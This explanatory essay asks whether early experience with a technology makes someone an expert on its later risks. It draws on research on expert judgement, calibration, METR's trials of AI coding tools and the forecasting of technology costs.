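# Does seeing a technology's early stage make someone an expert on its later risks?

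## The claim that early experience confers expertise on later risk

Early exposure to a technology means direct experience of it in its first years, as a builder, a user or a close observer. People with this experience often speak with authority about the technology's future, and journalists, courts and legislators seek them out. For example, an engineer who worked on early reactors might give evidence about nuclear safety. The founders of deep learning, the method behind most present-day AI systems, disagree publicly about the dangers of AI. Listeners have to infer from what these people saw at the beginning what will happen in the mature stage, the later period when the technology is more capable, more widely used or built differently.

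The claim behind this practice has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, an early builder's opinion is some evidence about the risk, so a listener should worry somewhat more on learning that the builder is worried, and somewhat less on learning that the builder is relaxed. In the strong version, early exposure justifies high confidence on the speaker's part, or justifies other people in adopting the speaker's estimate in place of their own. The weak version is easy to accept but seldom settles an argument. Having been there when the technology was built is not nearly enough to support the strong version, which would settle many.

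### What builders, users and observers are in a position to know

Builders know how the parts work, what they cost and which designs failed. Users know the habits and workarounds that develop around a product, and what happens when it breaks. Observers, such as reporters, investors and regulators, may see many projects side by side without having built or used any of them. One person can fill all three roles over a career.

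Knowledge of a technology's early stage might inform several kinds of judgement. A trajectory forecast is about how fast the technology will improve, get cheaper or spread. A forecast of use is about who will take it up and for what. A risk judgement is about how likely and how severe its harms will be.

Someone who works on a technology early can be right about its cost and wrong about its risks, as an invented case shows. Ana helps design the first batteries for electric bicycles. She predicts that the cost of a battery will halve within six years, and it does. She also predicts that fires will be too rare to matter, because she has not seen one in four years of laboratory testing. Ten years later, fires are a serious problem in apartment buildings, where riders use cheap replacement chargers and leave batteries charging in the hallway overnight. A courier who rode one of the early bicycles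 could have told her that riders charged batteries in hallways, though he had no idea what a battery would cost. Ana's daily work informed her cost forecast, but the fire risk depended on chargers she had never tested and buildings she had never visited, so her success with costs is little reason to trust her on fires.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of the psychological research, Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out that financial analysts can put a reasonable value on a company's stock but cannot reliably predict how its price will change. The same analyst, with the same data about the same company, can be an expert at valuing the stock without being an expert at predicting its price.

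### Expertise as performance

Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge of one domain, gained through experience or training, that lets a person repeatedly do that domain's tasks better than others. Their definition doesn't include reputation or length of service. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly distinguishes experts from people who are widely believed to be experts. He requires an expert to have a substantial stock of true beliefs about the subject and the ability to use it to answer new questions correctly. Questions about a technology's mature stage are new in this sense to someone who worked on its early stage.

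Experience may be necessary for this kind of expertise, but it is not enough. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give two examples in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). A person can have enormous experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, since anyone could do it as well at the first attempt. An astrologer has a skill that takes years to master, but that skill does not qualify them to advise on technical decisions.

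In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) compared the standing and performance of 123 professionals in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields across six workshops. Participants rated how well they and their peers would do, in some workshops after each person had introduced themselves for about a minute. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. Peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, but the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. On the final answers, which participants gave after seeing or discussing one another's estimates, the correlation between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative figure means that more esteemed people came closer to the truth. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

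Seniority may well help a little despite that result. The groups had only 13 to 25 members each, too few to detect a modest advantage, and five of the six final correlations were negative (one of them only just). All the participants were also there because they had some relevant training or experience, so the results apply only to rankings among professionals. Burgman and colleagues accept that professionals generally beat the public at estimating facts in their own area.

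Two other studies also found little evidence that experience improves judgement. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people made estimates about natural resource management. Age, title and past work as an adviser made no clear difference to performance, though people who had published at least one report or paper matched their confidence to their success somewhat better. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Accuracy had no detectable relation to education, publications or experience, but it was related to skill with numbers. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a finding lay outside their expertise.

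Fame is a particularly poor substitute for a track record when it rests on a single bold prediction. Larrick and Feiler cite work by Denrell and Fang showing that economists whose extreme predictions had come true made much worse predictions later than their colleagues did.

### Doing the work and speaking its language

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with contributors. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, add that contributors have interactional expertise too. Talk alone cannot teach anyone to do the work, but in their view it can teach people to understand the work well enough to make technical judgements. An early builder has contributory expertise. An observer starts with neither kind and may gain interactional expertise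 after long immersion. An early user may be a contributory expert in operating the technology and know very little about its design.

Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, but he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two trials. In the first, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a practising gravitational-wave physicist, and nine other physicists read the anonymous answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist. In 2015, after some years of looser contact with the field, Collins answered eight new questions, which four gravitational-wave physicists marked out of 32. He scored 25. Three specialists in the field averaged 27, three astronomers and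 astrophysicists from the specialists' department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17.

A reviewer in Physics World objected that a physicist from another specialty would still referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who had only learned the language, because experience of doing physics must count for more. The 2015 scores provide little support for that objection, since physicists from neighbouring specialties scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. But the groups were tiny, and a test of verbal questions favours people who are good at talking. Refereeing also requires checking calculations, which Collins could not do.

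The way Collins's knowledge decayed may be more useful for this question. He felt sure that the physicists were wrong on one point because he remembered an explanation of gravitational disturbance that mainly blamed moving air. That explanation had been right ten years earlier, but the field had since concluded that ground vibrations mattered far more, and he had missed the change. He had also lost track of the people in the field. He kept emails about a new signal from 45 people and knew roughly 20 of them, where a few years earlier he might have known 40. Collins considers that loss harder to repair than the technical gaps.

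A pioneer who has moved on can also lose expertise as the field changes. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, counts someone as an expert in a field at a particular time only if they then have enough of the evidence and enough skill in interpreting it. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, gives the example of Newton, who was an expert physicist in the seventeenth century but would not be one by today's standards. Someone who left a technology after its first decade may remain an expert on the technology as it was in that decade.

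### The inference in five steps

The forum essay *Evaluating expertise* describes two ways of assessing an expert directly. One is to look only at how accurate the person's past predictions were. The other is to look inside, at the features that ought to make the person accurate, and it is the natural choice when no track record exists. Long-range risk judgements about a new technology mostly fall in that position, since the mature stage has not arrived. So the claim has to go through these questions:

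1. What did the person observe?
2. What did the person learn from it?
3. Does the lesson carry over to the mature stage?
4. Does it bear on harm?
5. How much confidence follows?

Observation is the easiest to check. Goldman compares a layperson choosing between rival experts to a juror hearing rival eyewitnesses. A juror with no opinion about the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Early exposure similarly establishes that a person was present, but they must have been at the relevant scene, and Ana was in a laboratory, not the hallways. An eyewitness also reports what has already happened, while a risk judgement about the mature stage concerns something nobody has witnessed.

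What a person learned is harder to establish, because one observation can support several lessons. Four years without a fire might mean that the cells were safe, that the technicians were careful, or that four years was too short a test. Whether people learn the right lesson from practice depends partly on how quickly and clearly they find out that they were wrong.

In 2000, Collins argued with Barry Barish about whether lessons from a prototype would carry over to a larger machine. Barish directed LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. He argued that the noise in a 40-metre prototype was already about as low as the large detectors required, and that the longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity they needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration planned for the large detectors. It had not, and Barish agreed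 that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he regarded this as tedious engineering rather than a fundamental obstacle. LIGO did detect gravitational waves in 2015, so the difficulty did not prevent it from working. Collins's question was still fair, and anyone who argues from an early version to a later one can be asked how the two differ and whether the lesson depends on any of the differences.

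Even a lesson that remains valid may have little to do with harm. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Questions about the risks of a mature technology are usually hybridized too. Engineering may explain how a battery ignites, but the number of deaths also depends on housing, consumer behaviour and what regulators do. Ballantyne's cautionary example is the chemist Linus Pauling, a winner of two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Researchers ran studies and found no such effects. Pauling's knowledge of chemistry was relevant to vitamin C, but his claim needed evidence about patients.

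Confidence in an argument from early experience has to reflect every step. Suppose a listener thinks each of four steps is 80 per cent likely to hold: Ana observed the relevant facts, she drew the right lesson from them, the lesson still applies at the later stage, and it bears on harm. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. If any step fails, her conclusion may still be true, but her early experience no longer supports it and she needs other grounds.

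### Calibration and base rates

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If Ana makes twenty forecasts with 90 per cent confidence and eighteen come true, she is well calibrated at that level. If only fourteen (70 per cent) come true, she is overconfident. People typically perform roughly like this, according to Larrick and Feiler. Weather forecasters do much better. When forecasters in a 1977 study put the chance of rain at 90 per cent, it rained 90 per cent of the time.

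Knowing more does not by itself cure overconfidence. In an experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, information technology specialists gave more accurate estimates than undergraduates on questions about their field, but they also gave narrower ranges. Both groups meant their ranges to contain the true figure 90 per cent of the time, but for both the ranges did so less than half the time. Collins and Evans observe an opposite tendency among researchers at the centre of a scientific dispute, who become certain more slowly than colleagues just outside it. The researchers at the centre keep hearing the other side's arguments, while those outside get condensed accounts. Close involvement can evidently raise or lower confidence, and pioneers who no longer hear objections have lost one check on theirs.

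Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and a pioneer may offer only one. If Ana puts the chance of a serious fire problem at 10 per cent and the problem occurs, she may have misjudged the risk, or she may have been right and the less likely outcome happened. A listener can still ask about the base rate, which is how often an event happens across comparable cases. In a hypothetical group of 200 new consumer products, 10 went on to cause serious harm, a base rate of 5 per cent. Early builders had warned about 6 of the 10 harmful products and about 38 of the 190 harmless ones.

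| | Builder warned | Builder did not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm followed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No serious harm | 38 | 152 | 190 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

A warning raises the chance of serious harm from 5 per cent to 6 in 44, or about 14 per cent, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 4 in 156, or under 3 per cent. With these figures the weak version of the claim is true, because a listener should raise or lower their estimate of the risk depending on whether a builder warns. The strong version is false, because a listener who believed every warning would be wrong about six times in seven. If the builders had warned about only 2 of the harmless products, 6 of their 8 warnings would have been right, and it would make sense to almost defer to them. The builders notice the same share of real dangers in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires counting the warnings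 about harmless products as well as the warnings that came true.

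## When experience produces reliable judgement

Two groups of psychologists have studied professional judgement and formed opposite impressions of it. Researchers in naturalistic decision making watch people such as firefighters and nurses at work to learn how they succeed. Researchers on heuristics and biases study the mental short cuts that cause systematic errors, often through laboratory experiments. Gary Klein, from the first group, and Daniel Kahneman, from the second, spent several years working through their differences. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they reported that they agreed about most of the subject. Experience produces trustworthy intuition under certain conditions, and a listener can check for those conditions even when the speaker has no track record.

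### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein take their account of intuition from Herbert Simon, who studied how chess players think. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation lets the expert retrieve information from memory, and that information provides the answer. He concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a child who recognises a dog, and neither may be able to list the features they relied on.

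Chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, but this ability is specialised. In an experiment Larrick and Feiler describe, masters who looked briefly at a board from a real game recalled the position more accurately than novices did. They had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

Klein and two colleagues found a similar skill in the commanders of firefighting companies. Most commanders thought of only one possible action, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they could not fix the problem, they moved on to the next most plausible action. Drawing on more than a decade of real and imagined fires, they could anticipate how flames would spread and notice signs that a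 house was about to collapse.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so experience with adult patients could have misled a nurse in this unit. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then wrote a training programme for new staff.

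### Valid cues and practice with feedback

If skilled intuition is recognition, it depends on two conditions, according to Kahneman and Klein. People must work in a high-validity environment, where observable cues have a stable relation to later outcomes. They must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback.

A burning house usually meets both conditions for an experienced commander. It probably gives some sign before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether a judgement was right. The stock market fails the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a rise in a share's price would already have raised the price. A skyscraper fire fails the second when the building's heat shielding has unexpected damage. There may be valid cues to how the building will behave, but the firefighters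 have had no chance to learn them.

An environment can have high validity and still contain a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at identifying favourable bets.

Kahneman and Klein's main contrast to firefighting and nursing is long-range political forecasting. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and they attribute this more to the task than to the experts. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. This thought experiment is persuasive about wars and revolutions, which can depend on one person, but less so about quantities that change slowly, such as the size of a population. Whether to dismiss a pioneer's long-range claims therefore depends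 on their subject.

People learn less from practice when they get feedback on only some cases. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how the people they hired turn out, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Similarly, a shop manager who sells out knows that demand exceeded the stock, but not by how much, and over time such managers underestimate demand. An early builder who knows a great deal about the design that went into production may know very little about how the rejected designs would have performed.

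### Two tasks scored on Shanteau's list

Shanteau (1992) suggested in *Competence in experts* that research on experts conflicted because decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on more static subjects, such as physics. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants showed expertise, but experienced stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

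Shanteau also listed task features associated with good and poor performance. The table below applies his list to two tasks people might give a pioneer: finding the faults in an early version of a machine, and judging how much harm its successors will do in thirty years. The ratings are approximate.

| Goes with good performance | Goes with poor performance | Debugging an early machine | Judging harm in thirty years |
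|---|---|---|---|
| The object of judgement is static | It keeps changing | Good: most faults stay put during the search | Poor: the machine and its uses will change |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Good | Poor: harm depends on users, firms and regulators |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree | Good | Poor |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Good | Poor |
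| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | Good: wrong guesses are routine | Mixed: expectations vary with the audience |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Mixed: new faults, but a familiar method | Poor |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Good: often within hours | Poor: decades away |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Good: the engineer can measure and test | Mixed: data exist on past harms only |
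| The problem splits into parts | It does not split | Good | Mixed: the parts affect one another |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Mixed: a new machine has few diagnostic tools | Poor |

Debugging gets eight good ratings and two mixed ones, while the thirty-year judgement gets seven poor and three mixed. These totals are only a rough guide, because the features overlap and may not matter equally. Repetition and feedback matter most because intuition cannot develop without them. An engineer may repair hundreds of faults in a year and soon learn whether each repair worked. No one can practise thirty-year forecasts that often, and some pioneers will die before the result of their first forecast is known.

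Judgements about a task can become more reliable as people in the field build up records, instruments and agreed definitions of failure. In this respect, a technology's early years are a bad time to learn about harm, because there are few past cases to compare and people may not yet agree on what counts as a serious accident.

These conditions apply to intuition, but a pioneer can also reason deliberately about harm, using what other people have learned. Larrick and Feiler use the example of poisonous mushrooms. People today don't have to eat them to learn which ones are dangerous, because earlier people fell ill and onlookers took note. Similarly, a pioneer who has studied how older technologies injured people may have a well-founded opinion about a new one. But that opinion comes from the study, which someone who arrived later could also have done.

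### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Quick, clear feedback can still mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" for settings in which experience tends to produce wrong intuitions. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, retell a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The physician was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions invariably came true. Kahneman and Klein explain that he did not wash his hands, so his examinations were spreading the infection. Without feedback, he might have been less confident and done less harm.

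Larrick and Feiler use the term more broadly, to cover feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. For instance, doctors often see only the patients who come back, which can give them a false impression of how well the first treatment worked. An engineer who tests a new machine on colleagues has a similar problem. The colleagues know which parts get hot and which buttons not to press together, so they can use a dangerous machine safely, which makes it look safe for everyone, especially if they are careful.

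### Skilled at one task and not the next

Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it. Kahneman and Klein think most professions have this mix, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with "hard" data, such as what customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. The financial analysts mentioned earlier can value a stock but not predict its price.

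Kahneman thought fractionated expertise helped to explain overconfidence. A financial analyst knows a lot about a company and gets plenty of feedback on some tasks, mostly short-term ones, but feedback on long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. The analyst then applies the confidence earned on short-term tasks to long-term judgements. An engineer who has been right about hundreds of repairs is in much the same position when a journalist asks how dangerous the technology will be in thirty years.

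### Why confidence is a poor sign of accuracy

A correct intuition and a mistaken one can feel the same to the person having them. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends more on how well the available information fits together than on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence can therefore produce a very confident judgement. Ten stories about a machine's reliability will agree with one another if they all come from the same laboratory, but the other nine add little to the first.

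People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked, without noticing. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people asked to guess her final grades immediately think of ones as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is only weakly related to later grades. They judge how precocious she was and turn that judgement into a grade. Someone who remembers an early technology as tame, or as frightening, could make the same substitution when asked about its risks decades later.

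People may still feel certain of their judgement after seeing good evidence that it is unreliable. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

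Experienced people can misjudge even a technology's present effect on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI programming tools for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, a developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned the task to one condition. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, and they mainly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models.

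The researchers compared completion times under the two conditions. They also asked the developers afterwards how AI had affected their speed, and collected forecasts from specialists in economics and machine learning. The last column below converts each percentage into the time a one-hour task would take with AI.

| | Effect of AI on completion time | A one-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
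| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, and doing the work barely changed their minds. The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2 to 39 per cent, but it excludes a speedup. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They caution that the result applies to experienced developers on large, mature projects with high standards. The developers were experts on their own code, but only 44 per cent had used Cursor before.

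Nate Rush, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not fully explain why the developers misjudged their speed. A likely reason is that developers do each task only once, either with AI or without it. They find out whether the code works, but not how long the same task would have taken with the other method. Years of programming may therefore improve their judgement of code without improving their judgement of a tool's effect.

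In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools, involving 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI's effect on completion time had become difficult to measure. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers, with an interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero.

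METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how newer tools affect speed. Even so, the developers in the first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

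More recent estimates by users also call for caution. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff had learned from the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected or do different work.

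Staff at the AI company Anthropic gave a much higher figure in informal polls in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two numbers measure different things, since one person's productivity can rise much faster than a whole company's progress. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

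### Noticing that something is abnormal

Klein replies to sceptics about expertise that real experts often notice when a case is abnormal. Some physicians, for example, can tell that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein think experts can have this ability even though confidence is unreliable. An expert notices an anomaly by comparing the outside world with a pattern learned from experience, but judging whether an intuition is sound requires knowing where it came from, which people are bad at.

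Klein also observed that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist questions outside their competence. A structural engineer, for example, may refer a client to another who works with different materials. People in these jobs have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. A pioneer interviewed about harms decades away may have none of these, and so may answer questions outside their competence even if they would decline such questions in their technical work.

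Familiarity with an early technology could still help someone notice a change. Ana, the battery designer in the earlier example, knows that her packs cooled quickly after charging. If a new pack stays warm for hours, she may suspect a problem where a newer colleague sees nothing unusual. Her observation would be a good reason to inspect the pack, but she could not use it to estimate how many fires to expect. She could raise a false alarm, because a new kind of cell might safely run warmer. She might also miss a danger that shows none of the signs she knows.

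Klein's "premortem" is one way to use such knowledge without asking for a probability. Members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down reasons why. Ana might suggest a fault that the rest of the team has missed.

The research on the neonatal nurses offers a way to check her suspicion about the warm pack. An interviewer could ask her about particular batteries that worried her and work out which signs she was responding to. Engineers could then test whether packs with those signs fail more often than others. If so, people who never saw the first electric bicycles can learn to look for the same signs.

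## What the early years reveal about a technology's pace

Seeing a technology's early stage should help most with forecasting its trajectory. Engineers and buyers can measure what a technology costs every year, so forecasters soon discover their mistakes. The costs of many technologies also fall at a fairly steady rate for decades.

Someone who worked in solar or nuclear power in 1958 had almost no cost history to show which of the two would get cheaper. The first commercial nuclear plant had opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. In 1956, solar cells that could generate one watt in full sunlight cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 prices. By 2013 the price was $0.82, about 2,330 times lower, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* The cost of electricity from American nuclear plants,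 however, later rose by a factor of two or three.

### Two rules for falling costs

Forecasters who extrapolate costs mostly use one of two rules. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage every time total production doubles. The cost of battery packs falls by 28% with each doubling, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025).

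Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules usually agree because production tends to grow, and costs to fall, at steady rates. A forecast based only on dates and prices is therefore nearly as good as one that also uses production figures.

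### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far off such forecasts typically are. They modeled a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of each year's cost equals the logarithm of the previous year's cost plus a constant trend and a random shock. Logarithms make equal percentage changes the same size, so a fall from $100 to $90 counts as much as a fall from $10 to $9.

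In this random walk model, shocks are permanent. If a factory finds a cheaper process, the cost drops and the trend continues from the new, lower level. Earlier researchers usually fitted a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and assumed that costs would return to the line after a good or bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

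A forecaster needs very little information. They work out the average yearly change in cost over a recent period and extend it from today's cost. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because the yearly changes add up to the total change.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene, electric cookers and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. For the remaining 53, they used past data to make every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, basing each on five yearly changes, and checked all 6,391 forecasts against the recorded costs. The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts were, at about the rate the model predicted. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model implied, because a surprisingly good year tends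 to follow another good year, but a version that allowed for this fitted well.

These results are encouraging if we already know that a technology is one of those that improve, but nobody knows that in its first years. An engineer at an early nuclear plant might reasonably have expected costs to fall. Farmer and Lafond selected technologies using their whole price histories, so their error estimates are probably too low for forecasts made in a technology's early years.

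### How much a short record matters

The size of the expected error depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches and how much data the forecaster has. Call the number of years ahead *t* and the number of years of data *m*. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error, measured relative to the technology's estimated year-to-year volatility, is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The first *t* in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. More data cannot reduce this term. The term t²/m comes from misjudging the trend. A small error in the estimated yearly change pushes the forecast further from the truth each year, but a longer record gives a better estimate.

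For a forecast 20 years ahead, five years of data give 20 + 400/5, which is 100. Thirty years of data give 20 + 400/30, or about 33. These are squared errors, so the typical error is the square root, and it is about 1.7 times larger with the short record. The disadvantage is smaller for nearer dates:

| Years ahead | t + t²/m with 5 years of data | t + t²/m with 30 years of data | Typical error with 5 years, relative to 30 |
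|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 30 | 13.3 | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 100 | 33.3 | 1.7 times |

Cost forecasts are much less accurate when they rely on a short record. Suppose a technology's costs are as volatile as those of solar panels, and a forecaster expects it to cost $1 in 20 years. With 30 years of data, an error of typical size would put the true cost at about $0.42 or $2.40. With five years of data, it would put the true cost at about $0.22 or $4.50. Five years of data also give a poor estimate of how volatile the costs are. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) adjusts for this, doubling the result for five years of data but raising it by only 7 per cent for 30 years.

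When Farmer and Lafond based their hindcasts on longer periods, up to 16 years, the errors shrank roughly as the model predicted. They also found that costs were more volatile for technologies whose costs fell faster, so the pace of a fast-moving technology is especially hard to measure in its early years. An engineer who left after five years and still relies on that period's trend will probably predict prices less accurately than a newcomer who looks up 30 years of them.

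A trend can also change speed. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that since about 2010, the cost of launching a kilogram into space has fallen faster for each increase in the total launched. Farmer and Lafond left such changes in their 53 histories, so their error estimates include the effect of those changes.

### What a price list leaves out

Farmer and Lafond made their forecasts without using any information about why a particular cost had risen or fallen, so anyone with the same prices could have made the same forecasts. Ana, the battery designer, predicted that costs would halve in six years, or fall about 11 per cent a year. If battery prices had been falling at that rate, a newcomer could have made the same prediction from past prices.

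She would have had an advantage if her company alone had the prices. Firms often treat cost data as proprietary, as Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*. That advantage lasts only until someone publishes the figures. She would have a more lasting advantage if she knew something others couldn't learn from the prices, such as why the trend has held so far or which obstacle is close.

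Wind power shows how such knowledge could be useful. In 1980 it cost less than a tenth as much as solar power, but it now costs slightly more on average. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) divided the investment cost of each technology into the main equipment and everything else, including installation and permits. Both parts have fallen by about 12 per cent a year for solar. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, but the other costs of wind power have not fallen.

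If these trends continue, the other costs will make up a growing share of wind power's cost, and the total will stop falling at about $35 per megawatt-hour. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind to cost about $43 in 2050 and solar about $8, or $12 to $15 if they use Wright's law and assume that solar's growth slows. A graph of wind power's total cost would not have shown that it was approaching a floor, because cheaper turbines kept lowering the total.

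Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that turbines became cheaper relative to their output partly because they became bigger, which also made them harder to install. A site engineer might have noticed the installation problem long before anyone assembled the statistics. Component data can become available late. For example, the solar figures for costs other than the panels only go back to 2000. But once someone has collected the figures, an outsider can find the same problem, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did with a database of about 20,000 entries.

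Insiders can also be wrong about why a trend held. Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that solar electricity became about a thousand times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels entered global markets in 2007. Yet many people think China is the main reason solar power became cheap, and a person who joined the industry in 2007 could easily have made the same mistake. Anyone who had seen the older prices would know better, whether or not they had worked in the industry since the 1970s.

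Inside knowledge may be most useful when there is too little price data to choose between explanations. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines the cost of equipment that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Forecasters have to decide, for instance, whether experience with one design also makes other designs cheaper. Reasonable answers can lead to very different cost forecasts, even with the same assumed rate of learning. An engineer who knows which parts the designs share could help forecasters choose between the answers years before there is enough price data to do so.

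### Which fields forecasters got right

Cost trends apply to technologies that already exist, but forecasters also try to predict new ones. In 1967, Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned prominent futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade the list on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was in the top two categories. About 45 per cent met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

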